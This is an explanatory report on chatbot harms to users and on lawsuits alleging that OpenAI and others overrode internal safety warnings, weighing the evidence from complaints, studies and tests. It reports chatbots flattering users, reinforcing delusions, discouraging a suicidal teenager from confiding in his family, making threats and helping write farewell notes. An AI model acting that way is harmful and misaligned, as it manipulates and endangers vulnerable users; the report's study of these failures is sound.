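# Chatbot harms to users and the warnings safety staff gave before release

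## How chatbots are tested before release, and what counts as evidence of a warning

A chatbot is a program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. OpenAI's ChatGPT is the best known. Meta offers chatbots inside its social networks, and Character.AI specialises in companion chatbots, which are designed for friendship, romance or emotional support. Since 2024, families and US states have sued chatbot makers over suicides, delusions, sexual conversations with minors and dangerous medical advice. Many of the suits claim that the company's own safety staff or testers saw the danger and said so before the product was released. An internal warning here means a safety concern that a company's staff or hired testers raised with the people who decide on a product's release.

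Matthew and Maria Raine brought the first suit of this kind against OpenAI in August 2025, after their son Adam died by suicide at 16. In their *First Amended Complaint*, a revised version of the filing that opened the lawsuit, they allege that safety staff wanted more time to test GPT-4o, the model that OpenAI launched in ChatGPT in May 2024, and that the chief executive, Sam Altman, "personally overruled them". A complaint does not by itself prove what it alleges. OpenAI replied in court that Adam's death, "while devastating, was not caused by ChatGPT", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). The company also argued that Adam had misused the chatbot and that GPT-4o had passed thorough mental health testing before release, according to 1001rss' *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*. In *Our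 approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI added that the original complaint had used selective portions of the chats.

Both quoted sentences could be true. A chief executive may overrule the safety staff on a product that did not cause a particular death, and a product may cause a death that nobody at the company foresaw.

Other plaintiffs have since made the same charge. In a June 2026 case, the *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (Tech Justice Law Project, 2026) alleges that Altman "personally overruled his safety team". On October 14, 2026, eight state attorneys general announced suits against OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) points out that these eight suits share the same lawyers and large identical passages. Because the suits repeat one account of events, their number is weak evidence that the account is right.

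### How companies make and change a chatbot

Developers build the underlying model in stages. In pretraining, they train a neural network to predict the next word across a very large body of text, which gives it knowledge and fluency but no particular way of behaving. They then fine-tune it on examples of the kind of answers they want, written by people or by existing models. Next, they use reinforcement learning. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model writes responses to a prompt, the developers rate them, and training makes the higher-rated responses more likely and the lower-rated ones less likely.

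The ratings come from reward signals, which are separate scores for whether an answer is correct, helpful, safe, in line with the company's written rules for the model, and liked by users. The developers choose how much each score counts, and a bad choice changes the model's character. If pleasing the user counts for too much, the model becomes sycophantic, meaning that it tends to flatter and agree with users at the expense of truth or their interests. Lambert (2025) argues in the essay *Sycophancy and the art of the model* that a model trained on several rewards will always optimize for the simplest one. The essay also traces sycophancy to cases where the same person writes the prompt and rates the answer, which is how a thumbs-up button in a chat window works.

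Companies can also change a chatbot without any training by editing the system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives at the start of every conversation. An edit can take effect within hours.

Testing continues after launch. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year, aimed at personality and helpfulness, and each combined many small changes that engineers had tested separately. The product's name stayed the same, but a warning is direct evidence only about the version that was tested. Adam Raine used ChatGPT regularly from September 2024 until April 2025, probably across more than one version of GPT-4o. What testers thought of the model in May 2024 is therefore only indirect evidence about the version he used in his last weeks.

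### The usual checks

Pre-deployment testing means all the checks a company makes before the public can use a model or product. OpenAI has described its sequence of checks in unusual detail, and Lambert calls them standard practice, so they are a fair guide to what the larger companies do.

Developers begin with offline evaluation, scoring the model on a fixed set of prompts before any user sees it. This is inexpensive and repeatable, and lets them compare versions, but a score covers only the situations in the set. The Raines emphasize this weakness, alleging that OpenAI originally tested GPT-4o on single prompts, one harmful question at a time. They base this on a report on safety tests that OpenAI published with its later model GPT-5. By their account, GPT-4o scored 100 percent on requests for self-harm instructions in the single-prompt tests, but 73.5 percent in tests with several rounds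 of conversation. The *First Amended Complaint* also quotes an OpenAI post of August 2025 conceding that safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions". The lower score appeared 15 months after GPT-4o's launch, so it is good evidence of a gap in the early tests but weak evidence that anyone knew of the gap at the time.

In red teaming, people or programs try to make a model behave harmfully. OpenAI wrote in May 2025 that its own staff and outsiders did this for its most advanced models and for risky new kinds of product. By that description, a routine update to an existing model might not be red teamed.

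Experienced model designers at OpenAI then spend hours using the new version and judge whether it responds as it should. Staff call these sessions "vibe checks." The designers don't give the model a score, and the company concedes that taste plays a part.

In an A/B test, the company gives different versions of the product to different groups of users and compares what they do. OpenAI looks at thumbs up and thumbs down, which of two answers people prefer, and patterns of use. An A/B test is already a small release, because real users have the new version. It is also a poor way to detect sycophancy, because people tend to like being agreed with.

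Someone then has to weigh the evidence and decide whether to release the model. Lambert estimates that there are hundreds of separate signals and thinks engineers habitually trust measurements over gut feelings. OpenAI trusted its measurements in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o that some of its testers had said felt slightly off.

### Who can stop a launch

The people who run the tests usually cannot block a release. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of internal leaders recommends what safeguards a model needs, and the company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation. The group also advises on whether a model is safe enough to deploy, according to OpenAI's announcement of that version. A committee of the board oversees these decisions and can delay a release until safety concerns are resolved (OpenAI, 2025).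 OpenAI announced the committee in May 2024, the month it launched GPT-4o.

Under these rules, then, the leadership has the authority to overrule safety staff. Whether an allegation that it did so is serious depends on what the staff had found, how firmly they said it, and why the leadership went ahead.

The framework also has a narrow scope, dealing with potentially catastrophic dangers such as help with building a biological weapon, help for hackers, or a model that escapes human control. Fortune (2025) reported that the April 2025 version allowed the release of a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. In May 2026 OpenAI published a companion document to show how its practices fit Californian and European law (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists risk tiers for cyber offense, CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear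 weapons), harmful manipulation and loss of control. A lonely user's growing dependence on a chatbot fits none of these well, though harmful manipulation is the closest. In August 2026 OpenAI dissolved the team responsible for monitoring catastrophic risks and gave its duties to other groups, according to a machine-written summary, OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026).

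Testing for misuse differs from testing for harm to ordinary users. A misuse test assumes a malicious person who wants something dangerous, and the model passes if it refuses. For an ordinary user in distress, harm may build up over weeks of friendly conversation in which no single reply breaks a rule, and a flat refusal may be the wrong response. In May 2025 OpenAI wrote that the safety tests able to block a launch were "mostly focused on direct harms performed by a malicious user". It also tested answers to high-stakes questions about suicide and health. Its release checks included no test for sycophancy, and it promised to add one and to let behaviour problems block a launch. More recently OpenAI has described new tests that simulate long conversations about mental health, which are much closer to the situations in the lawsuits.

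When someone claims that a company skipped or shortened safety tests, it matters which tests they mean. Testers could have spent months more checking a model for bioweapons and hacking risks without learning how it responds to a suicidal teenager.

### Three kinds of internal warning

Press reports and court papers use "warning" to mean a measured test result, an expert's judgment, or an objection to the process.

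OpenAI's plan for an "adult mode", a version of ChatGPT that would write erotica, produced two kinds of evidence, expert judgment and a measurement. Citing the Wall Street Journal, Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* reported that the company's council on wellbeing and AI, made up of eight researchers and experts, unanimously warned of unhealthy emotional dependence and predicted that minors would find a way to use the feature. The same article reported that the company's age check at one point misclassified minors as adults about 12 percent of the time. OpenAI later shelved the feature indefinitely after employees and investors raised concerns, according to Engadget's *OpenAI drops plans to release an adult chatbot* (2026).

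A measured result is the easiest of the three to check. Others can ask how the company ran the test and whether it resembled real use, and they can compare the figure with any standard the company had set itself. The 12 percent figure can be misread, since it is a share of the minors who went through the age check, not of all users.

Testers' judgment can catch problems that nobody has thought to measure, but it is vague, and hindsight makes it look more reliable than it is. Testers have doubts about many releases, and most of those doubts come to nothing, but people remember the one that came true. To know how much weight a tester's unease deserved, outsiders would need a record of the other launches that worried the same tester, which they almost never have.

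Some objections are about the testing process, such as that it had too little time or too few staff. The Raines' charge about red teaming is one example. Another is a press account, relayed in Windows Central's *ChatGPT’s safety guardrails allegedly loosened*, that OpenAI pressed its safety team to rush through a new testing protocol for GPT-4o. These objections don't identify a particular danger. If accurate, they show that the company had less reason for confidence than its public statements implied, but not that it knew the product would hurt someone.

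### Five grades of evidence

Sources differ in how well they show that a warning was given, regardless of how good the warning was. They fall into five grades, ordered from weakest to strongest in most cases.

1. An allegation in a complaint. Florida's suit accuses OpenAI of "suppressing internal safety warnings", in the words of Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*.
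2. A press report based on staff or other insiders. The Wall Street Journal's account of the adult mode warnings is one.
3. A company document produced in discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents and answer questions under oath. New Mexico's attorney general obtained internal Meta messages in which safety staff warned that chatbot companions open to minors were capable of sexual interactions, according to LexisNexis' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors*; Meta accused the state of cherry-picking.
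4. The company's own admission. Of its April 2025 decision to release the update in spite of its testers' doubts, OpenAI wrote that "this was the wrong call".
5. A finding by a court or jury. In the New Mexico case a jury decided allegations about child exploitation on Meta's platforms, the first jury to do so, DIGIT reported.

The grades are not independent. In their complaint, the Raines state that they speak from personal knowledge about their own acts and "upon information and belief" about everything else, including events inside OpenAI. They add "according to reports" to their claim that the company squeezed months of safety evaluation into one week. On that point, the complaint adds nothing to the journalism it relies on. If a newspaper then reports on the complaint, readers can mistake the same few insiders for three separate sources.

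Documents have a different weakness. An email is good proof that someone wrote it on a certain day, but the side that files it in court has picked it from many others. A trial partly corrects for this. The New Mexico jurors reviewed many of Meta's reports and much of its correspondence, and they also heard from executives, engineers and whistleblowers (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

In an earlier case against Character.AI, the judge let most of a family's claims proceed, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). At that stage a judge asks whether the allegations, if true, would amount to a valid claim. A ruling like this before trial is therefore not a finding that the allegations are true, which nobody has yet tested.

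### The legal terms

Four of the Raines' seven claims are for design defect and failure to warn, each pleaded once under strict product liability and once as negligence. In a design defect claim, the plaintiff argues that a product's design made it unreasonably dangerous. In a failure-to-warn claim, the plaintiff argues that the maker did not tell users about a risk it knew or should have known about. (This means a warning to customers, not an internal warning to management.) Under strict liability, the Raines need not show that OpenAI was careless, while for negligence they must show that it failed to take reasonable care.

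Courts can award punitive damages, on top of compensation for the loss, to punish a defendant for especially blameworthy conduct. Proof that managers knew of a danger and went ahead anyway can count heavily toward such an award, and can also help show negligence or a failure to warn.

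## What is known about how often and how chatbots harm users

How seriously a company should take a warning depends partly on how common the harm is and whether the chatbot causes it. Researchers have learned a good deal about how chatbots respond to people in distress, but much less about how many of those people end up worse off as a result. Nobody has a reliable estimate of the number of deaths.

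### The harms on record

The most serious allegation is that a chatbot encouraged someone to harm themselves. In the best-known case, ChatGPT periodically suggested that Adam Raine call a crisis hotline but also discouraged him from telling his family what he intended, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries's New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025). OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Raine's death. Hiding suicidal thoughts from other people may itself be dangerous. Sophie Rottenberg, who died at 29, told ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts but kept them from her therapist, parents and best friend, as Chatterjee reported in *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026).

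Users may not feel distressed when a chatbot reinforces their delusions. ChatGPT told a corporate recruiter in Toronto that he had invented a mathematical formula that would break the internet, and advised him to warn national security agencies.

Emotional dependence is harder to trace to a single moment. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who engaged in repeated sexual roleplay with a chatbot, asked it for a ritual message to preserve its personality, and then pasted the message into one conversation after another.

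Some of the strongest documentation of sexual conversations between chatbots and minors comes from warnings by Meta's safety staff in the New Mexico case. Meta says the state cherry-picked those messages. They describe what the product could do, but none of the studies below measured how many children had such conversations.

Chatbots can give dangerous medical advice to users who are also delusional. Shah and Morrin (2026), in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, describe a man in his thirties who went to an emergency department during a manic episode. His chatbot had appeared to confirm his delusions and had contradicted medical advice. The doctors did not consider the chatbot the primary cause of his illness.

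### How a conversation can go wrong

Most explanations start with sycophancy. Each time the chatbot agrees, the user has a reason to take an idea a little further. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, propose that delusions grow when a vulnerable person intensively uses a chatbot that flatters them and makes things up. *The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review, reports a stronger version called the "amplification spiral", in which the chatbot adapts its language and content to one person until it is helping to build the delusion rather than only failing to correct it.

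Moore, Anthis and colleagues collected 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm, had a language model label them, and checked a sample by hand. More than 70 percent of the chatbots' messages showed some form of sycophancy, and 37.5 percent attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas. But the researchers sought out people who reported harm and had no comparison group, so sycophancy may be nearly as common in harmless conversations.

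The length of a conversation also affects how often chatbots respond harmfully. A language model bases each reply on the conversation so far, so its earlier replies become part of the pattern it continues. In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of length using real transcripts from 18 people who had experienced delusions. They stopped the transcript at each user message, had a newer model write the next reply, and had another model score it. They then repeated the test with 350 earlier messages added before the same excerpts. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, the rate at which models failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0 to 41.1 percent.

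Longer excerpts may contain more bad replies to copy, so the researchers allowed for how often the same behaviour had already appeared. An extra 100 messages still raised delusional replies by about 4 percentage points and lowered replies that discouraged harm by about the same amount. This is decent evidence that safeguards weaken as conversations get longer, as OpenAI has conceded about its own. The method is somewhat artificial, though, because the newer model has to continue from replies that it might never have given.

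Memory could carry the problem from one chat into the next if a chatbot stores details about a user and draws on them later. This is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it. *DelusionEval* reran GPT-4o on excerpts from old transcripts and found delusional behaviour in 50.3 percent of its replies, compared with 86.2 percent of the original replies, most of which also came from GPT-4o. The paper lists memory and hidden instructions in the live product among the possible reasons for the difference. But the excerpts were chosen because the original replies were bad, so a second attempt would probably look better in any case.

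The evidence on humanlike tone is mixed. In the 19 users' logs, conversations lasted more than twice as long after either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest. After a user did so, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express romantic interest within three messages and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply that it was sentient. These are correlations. Romantic messages may keep people talking, or people who are already absorbed may be more likely to send them.

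Clinicians tend to describe the harm as gradual. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* argues that users drift into delusion or suicidal crisis over days or weeks, and that risk rarely appears at a single tipping point.

### OpenAI's estimates of users in crisis

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives the most direct figures on how many people are at risk. It estimates the share of users active in a given week who showed signs of three kinds of trouble. The table converts these shares into numbers of people using Hill and Valentino-DeVries's figure of 800 million weekly ChatGPT users.

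| Sign in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Equivalent number of people | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% (includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts) |
| Possibly heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

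Some people fall into more than one row, so the rows don't add up to a total.

Small detection errors can greatly distort estimates of rare events. Suppose that 0.01 percent of users showed signs of psychosis or mania, and that a detector caught all of them but also wrongly flagged 6 healthy users in every 10,000. The measured rate would be 0.07 percent, and six out of seven flagged users would be false alarms. OpenAI acknowledges this problem and calls its numbers an initial analysis that may change materially. Detectors can also miss cases, because people use euphemisms for suicide that a detector may not recognise. Mental health professionals told the Times that OpenAI may be understating the risk, because 5 to 15 percent of the population could be prone to delusional thinking. But that range describes how many people might be susceptible, while OpenAI counted users who showed signs in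 a particular week.

The bigger limitation is that the table counts users in distress, whether or not ChatGPT harmed them. It does not separate people who were already suicidal before opening ChatGPT from those who became suicidal while using it or those whom the conversation helped.

### Surveys and controlled trials

OpenAI had studied emotional effects a year earlier with the MIT Media Lab. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) surveyed 4,076 people in November 2024. Of these, 1,743 were "power users", who had been among the 1,000 heaviest users of ChatGPT's spoken conversation feature on at least one day. The other 2,333 came from a random sample of people who used that feature. The two groups gave broadly similar answers. Power users were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend, but only a minority in either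 group did. Respondents had chosen to answer a pop-up, so their answers may not represent users in general.

The same team ran automated detectors over more than 3 million conversations and found that a small number of users produced a disproportionate share of the emotional content. An average across all users would therefore reveal little about the people most likely to come to harm.

The MIT collaboration also included a trial in which researchers assigned 981 people to use different versions of ChatGPT, with different instructions, for 28 days. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports no significant effects from the assigned conditions, which is some evidence against the idea that a humanlike voice is dangerous in itself. In ordinary use, most of OpenAI's detectors for emotional content activated 3 to 10 times as often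 in voice conversations as in text, but people may choose voice when they want to talk about feelings.

The trial is better known for finding that the participants who used ChatGPT most reported more emotional dependence and less contact with other people. But participants chose how much to use it, so lonely people may have talked to the chatbot more. Everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so there was no comparison group of people who did not use a chatbot.

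*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned 183 people to spend 10 minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with a companion chatbot or playing word games. The chatbot had no significant overall effect on social health or relationships, but people with a stronger desire for social connection tended to see it as more human.

These results are reassuring about moderate use by ordinary people over a few weeks, but they are almost no help in judging the risk of rare crises. If 0.07 percent of users show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, the expected number of such users is 0.7 among 981 participants and 0.13 among 183. A trial of this size could finish without a crisis even if chatbots were seriously harming hundreds of thousands of people worldwide.

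### Evidence of benefit

Chatbots built for treatment have shown benefits in trials. In a randomised trial described in the chat-log paper by Moore and colleagues, adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders who used a generative AI chatbot improved significantly more than those on a waiting list. *The AWARE Framework for Assessing Patients' Use of AI* cites possible benefits for depression and anxiety from two mental health apps, Woebot and Wysa, but calls the evidence preliminary.

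Comparing a chatbot with a waiting list is a weak test, because people on the list get no new help. Results from a purpose-built product also don't carry over to ChatGPT, which its makers designed for everything from homework to programming. Still, 24 percent of American adults in one survey had used chatbots for mental health, and many people who do so have limited access to care and may realistically have no other help.

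Lawsuits and case reports are a poor source of evidence on chatbots' benefits because they leave out people who were helped, such as someone who decides against suicide after talking to a chatbot.

### Cases found by journalists and doctors

Hill and Valentino-DeVries counted nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. These cases show what such crises look like but can't be used to estimate how common the crises are, because reporters find the cases that families, lawyers or users disclose.

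Doctors' records are a more systematic source. Researchers in Denmark searched psychiatric notes for mentions of chatbots. According to PsyPost, they found 181 notes on 126 patients and judged that chatbot use had potentially harmful consequences for 38 of the patients. The most common problem was worsening delusions, in 11 patients. Aarhus University's *New research* reports that such mentions became more frequent over time. Growing chatbot use and greater interest among doctors would both produce that trend. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, the psychiatrist behind the study, thinks there are many more cases than those known, and that chatbots are risky for people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder.

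The closest American equivalent is *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026). The researchers searched the records of 215,712 people who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center between December 2022 and April 2026, and identified 28 (0.013 percent) whose psychosis had worsened with chatbot use. In 18 cases, they classed the chatbot as an "amplifier" of symptoms the patient already had. It seemed to bring on new symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three cases.

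Seventeen of the 28 were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 3 of 17 psychotic patients who had used chatbots for neutral purposes such as finding recipes. Bergson and colleagues infer that people in the early phase of psychosis may be especially vulnerable. This finding is useful to companies because people in a first episode usually have no diagnosis to disclose, so a safeguard that depended on users reporting a condition would miss them.

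Two other comparisons in the paper are weaker than they look. The authors write that their 0.013 percent converges with OpenAI's estimates, but they counted psychiatric patients over more than three years, while OpenAI counted users and messages in a week. They also note that 24 of the 28 interactions entered the records after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024, but more than half of the study period came after that date, and ChatGPT was gaining users throughout. The authors say that their design cannot establish causation.

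Individual case reports are detailed but cannot be generalised. In *Digital Echo Chambers*, Aquilina (2026) describes a 13-year-old girl who arrived at hospital with delusions of grandeur and hallucinations. Her parents had found thousands of chatbot messages going back three months, including replies suggesting that she had supernatural powers. She also had a fever and had not been sleeping, and doctors tested her extensively for physical causes. The messages show what the chatbot contributed to her beliefs, but not whether she would have become ill without it.

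### How many deaths would happen anyway

With so many users, terrible coincidences are certain. The World Health Organization estimates that about 9 in every 100,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year. Suppose that ChatGPT has no effect whatsoever, and that its 800 million weekly users die by suicide at that same rate. The expected number of deaths among them is

800,000,000 × 9 ÷ 100,000 = 72,000 a year,

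or about 1,400 a week. The true figure could be well above or below this, because ChatGPT's users differ from the world's population in age, income and country. Even so, a very large number of people will have used ChatGPT shortly before dying by suicide, and some of them will have talked to it about dying.

The three deaths in the Times' count therefore cannot show whether ChatGPT raises the suicide rate. A 1 percent change in risk would mean about 720 more or fewer deaths each year, and in either case the public record of lawsuits and news stories could look much as it does now.

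This arithmetic doesn't settle whether a chatbot harmed a particular person, which is what courts have to decide. A transcript in which a chatbot discourages a boy from confiding in his family is evidence in his case, whatever the average effect on other users.

Random assignment would be the best way to separate cause from coincidence across the whole population. Companies already assign users at random in A/B tests, so they could check whether one version of a chatbot produces more signs of crisis than another. The groups would have to be large, but a million users in each would be enough. At OpenAI's rate of 0.07 percent, about 700 of a million users would show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a week. If a more sycophantic version raised that by a fifth, another 140 people would show them, too many to attribute to chance. It would be wrong for a company to expose people to a version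 it believed harmful in order to find out, but it could analyse tests it was running for other reasons.

When a company replaces one model with another for all users on a known date, researchers could also compare psychiatric emergencies among its users just before and just after the change. They could follow individuals over time to see whether delusions began before or after heavy use and whether they eased when the person stopped. Bergson and colleagues want studies that follow patients forward in time and include their chat logs. In their chat-log paper, Moore and colleagues ask companies to share anonymised data on harmful and borderline events with independent researchers. Without such data, outsiders have mostly studied conversations that users and families chose to share.

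### Whether newer models do better

A chatbot's behaviour is much easier to test than its effects on people, and the evidence about behaviour has improved quickly. The largest independent test came in August 2026 from Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour. It simulated more than 50,000 conversations between 157 invented users in crisis and 77 variants of models released between May 2024 and July 2026. More than 30 clinical experts helped define the 14 behaviours that automated judges looked for.

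Transluce found that the newest models reinforced delusions or mania in roughly 2 to 36 percent of simulated conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69 to 82 percent for GPT-4o, Anthropic's Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5. It found almost no instances of newer models endorsing or facilitating suicide. Simulated users may behave differently from real ones, though OpenAI and Anthropic supplied anonymised patterns from real chats to make the simulated users more lifelike.

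The remaining harm tends to occur when a model treats a person's crisis as a task. Recent models would still help with fiction about suicide when details suggested that the user was writing about themselves. Axios' *Study* (2026) reports that replies increasingly contain both help and harm, as when a model urges someone to seek support but still writes the farewell note. OpenAI told Axios that the report "shows encouraging progress" and that the company had more work underway.

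Tests on real transcripts show a similar but less consistent pattern. In *DelusionEval*, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 showed delusional behaviour in 15.6 percent of its replies, compared with 50.3 percent for GPT-4o. GPT-5.4 also discouraged self-harm or violence in 63.2 percent of the relevant replies, compared with 25.0 percent in the original transcripts. But GPT-4o did worse than its predecessor, GPT-4 Turbo, which showed delusional behaviour in 32.3 percent of its replies. Among Anthropic's models, the large Opus 4.7 expressed a personal bond with the user about twice as often as the small Haiku 4.5. A company cannot assume that a more capable model will be safer for these users, and has to test each one.

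OpenAI's own results are consistent with the independent ones. Clinicians compared its October 2025 update of GPT-5 with GPT-4o on difficult conversations and found that the update gave 39 percent fewer undesirable replies about psychosis and mania, 52 percent fewer about suicide and self-harm, and 42 percent fewer where users seemed emotionally reliant. OpenAI decided what counted as desirable, and the clinicians agreed with one another only 71 to 77 percent of the time. On an automated test of more than 1,000 hard mental health conversations, the updated GPT-5 met OpenAI's standard 92 percent of the time, compared with 27 percent for the version released in August 2025. OpenAI made the test deliberately difficult, so neither figure describes ordinary use, but the gap shows that the August release could still be improved a great deal.

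Chatbots can also avoid harmful content and still respond poorly to a user in crisis. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm in which clinicians wrote the user's side, and scored them against a checklist for each conversation. The best model, Muse Spark 1.2, met 88.4 percent of the weighted criteria, and the median model met 71.4 percent. The median model scored 94.5 percent on avoiding harmful content but only 46.0 percent on calming the situation down. In 35.3 percent of the conversations where a model fully recognised the crisis, it still left out at least one step toward help that the clinicians had asked for, such as naming a particular crisis service. Most of those replies offered some other route to help, and the scores depend partly on reply length, so the 35.3 percent figure is not a rate of dangerous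 failures.

Chatbots still do worse in long conversations. Models in *DistressBench* averaged 74.2 percent on single exchanges and 68.5 percent on longer ones, even though nearly all of the longer ones had only three user messages. In a separate set of 20 red-team conversations with one small Google model, each about 40 exchanges long, 18 contained at least one violation, most often sycophancy. Testing by the company Mpathic, covered in Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026), found that six major models mostly avoided dangerous answers about suicide but struggled when the risk was subtle or built up slowly. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that its latest models stayed over 95 percent reliable in a set of difficult long conversations.

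None of these tests exactly reproduces what the people in the lawsuits used. Outsiders can now use GPT-4o only through OpenAI's interface for software developers, without the instructions, memory and safeguards it had in the ChatGPT app. Transluce cautions that the older models may have behaved differently in the app.

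## Early warnings that made OpenAI and Google hold back, and the rise of Character.AI

In 2020, two years before ChatGPT, a researcher at OpenAI was asking a language model about suicide and eating disorders. Around the same time, Google was refusing to release a chatbot its engineers had built. These cases are unusual because both companies held something back, but neither decision protected the public for long.

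### OpenAI and Replika

In 2020 OpenAI gave outside developers access to its language model GPT-3 through an API, which let their software send text to the model and receive its replies. Replika, an app in which people create an AI friend, used this access. Many users fell in love with their Replikas, and sexual exchanges were common, according to Artem Rodichev, then Replika's head of AI, whom Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed for their New York Times investigation.

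Use of the app boomed during the pandemic, and OpenAI's safety and policy researchers took a closer look. Steven Adler, one of those researchers, recalled that when Replika began charging for erotic messages, distraught users wrote on social media forums that they needed their companions "for managing depression, anxiety, suicidal tendencies." Some people were relying on OpenAI's model for therapy, which the company had not trained it to provide.

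Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, tested how the company's model handled questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts. It sometimes replied with disturbing, detailed guidance, though the Times doesn't report how often. She tested the model itself rather than the Replika app, which may have filtered or changed the replies before users saw them.

Staff argued about AI companionship and emotional manipulation in memos and on Slack. Krueger and some others thought it was risky to let Replika use the model, while their opponents thought adults should be free to do what they wanted. That argument is fairly strong when an adult wants an erotic conversation with a program, but much weaker when someone in a suicidal crisis asks for guidance. A company can allow the first while blocking the second.

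Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Replika and OpenAI parted ways after the debate, but they don't say why. OpenAI may have ended the arrangement because of the warnings, or Replika may have left over cost or because it wanted its own model. The Times also reports that OpenAI banned "adult content" in its rules for outside developers in 2021.

That rule covered erotic messages, which were only part of what the researchers had found. Krueger's tests were about self-harm and eating disorders, and the forum posts Adler remembered were about dependence, all of which a chatbot can cause without sending erotic messages.

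In 2023, Microsoft built OpenAI's technology into its Bing search engine. In long conversations the Bing chatbot made threats and told a Times columnist that it loved him, and OpenAI's staff again discussed how such models might manipulate people. But OpenAI did not study users' emotional attachment to ChatGPT until its 2024 project with MIT. In early 2025 its investigations team was searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not yet for signs of self-harm or distress. Later that year OpenAI also planned to lift the ban on erotica through an "adult mode", which it eventually shelved.

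Krueger told the Times that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen." This is well supported in a limited sense, because at least one employee saw that a model could give dangerous guidance to vulnerable people and told colleagues five years before the first wrongful death suit against the company. Krueger and Adler spoke under their own names about events they took part in, which is better evidence than an anonymous account, though they were recalling them several years later. Krueger's results apply directly only to GPT-3, but they show that OpenAI knew early on which questions to ask.

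### Google's refusal to release Meena and LaMDA

Google's caution is better known than OpenAI's, but there is less evidence of the reasons for it. According to the Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), Daniel De Freitas helped invent a chatbot called Meena at Google, and he and Noam Shazeer were later principal engineers on LaMDA, a language model designed for open-ended, humanlike conversation. Kentucky filed the complaint against the two men and their company, Character Technologies, which makes Character.AI.

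In its complaint, Kentucky alleges that Google considered Meena too dangerous to release because it did not meet the company's safety practices and standards, and that executives held LaMDA back over unresolved safety, ethical and moderation concerns. The complaint cites a news story for the LaMDA claim and makes much of its case about Meena "on information and belief". It quotes no internal Google document, so it doesn't show what Google's reviewers tested or which harms worried them. *Before Google Was Blamed for the Suicide of a Teen Chatbot User*, an article by Harrison Dupré for the news site Futurism, also says only that Google had "safety concerns".

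The closest thing to a first-hand explanation is an April 2023 interview with Shazeer. Asked why Google had not released LaMDA, he said that large companies "have concerns around launching products that can say anything". He described it as a matter of weighing a company's risk against its potential gain, and said that a startup could move faster. Elsewhere, the complaint says Shazeer publicly acknowledged that "too dangerous to release" was Google's view, but it gives no source for the quoted phrase, and the interview it does quote is milder.

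A product that "can say anything" might insult a customer, make up a scandal about a politician or encourage a suicidal child. A large company could refuse to launch it for fear of the first two alone. The interview is good evidence that Shazeer knew Google thought a release was risky, but not that anyone at Google had warned him about teenagers becoming attached to a chatbot.

The complaint's chronology is also inconsistent. In June 2022 a Google engineer, Blake Lemoine, said publicly that LaMDA showed signs of sentience. Google disputed this and dismissed him. According to the complaint, Google's executives decided against releasing LaMDA after this episode, and Shazeer and De Freitas, fully aware of the concerns, then left and immediately founded their company. But the complaint also dates the founding to 2021, before the episode, so it can't be why they left. Harrison Dupré also dates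 the founding to 2021 and writes that the two left together because they were frustrated by what they saw as red tape.

The evidence supports a narrower version of the allegation. Character.AI opened to the public on September 16, 2022, three months after the Lemoine controversy. By then its founders had seen a professional engineer become convinced that a chatbot they had helped build had feelings. This warning was more specific than anything known about the Meena decision because it concerned how people respond to a humanlike chatbot. The founders could hardly have missed it, although it did not come from a safety review and Lemoine was not a child.

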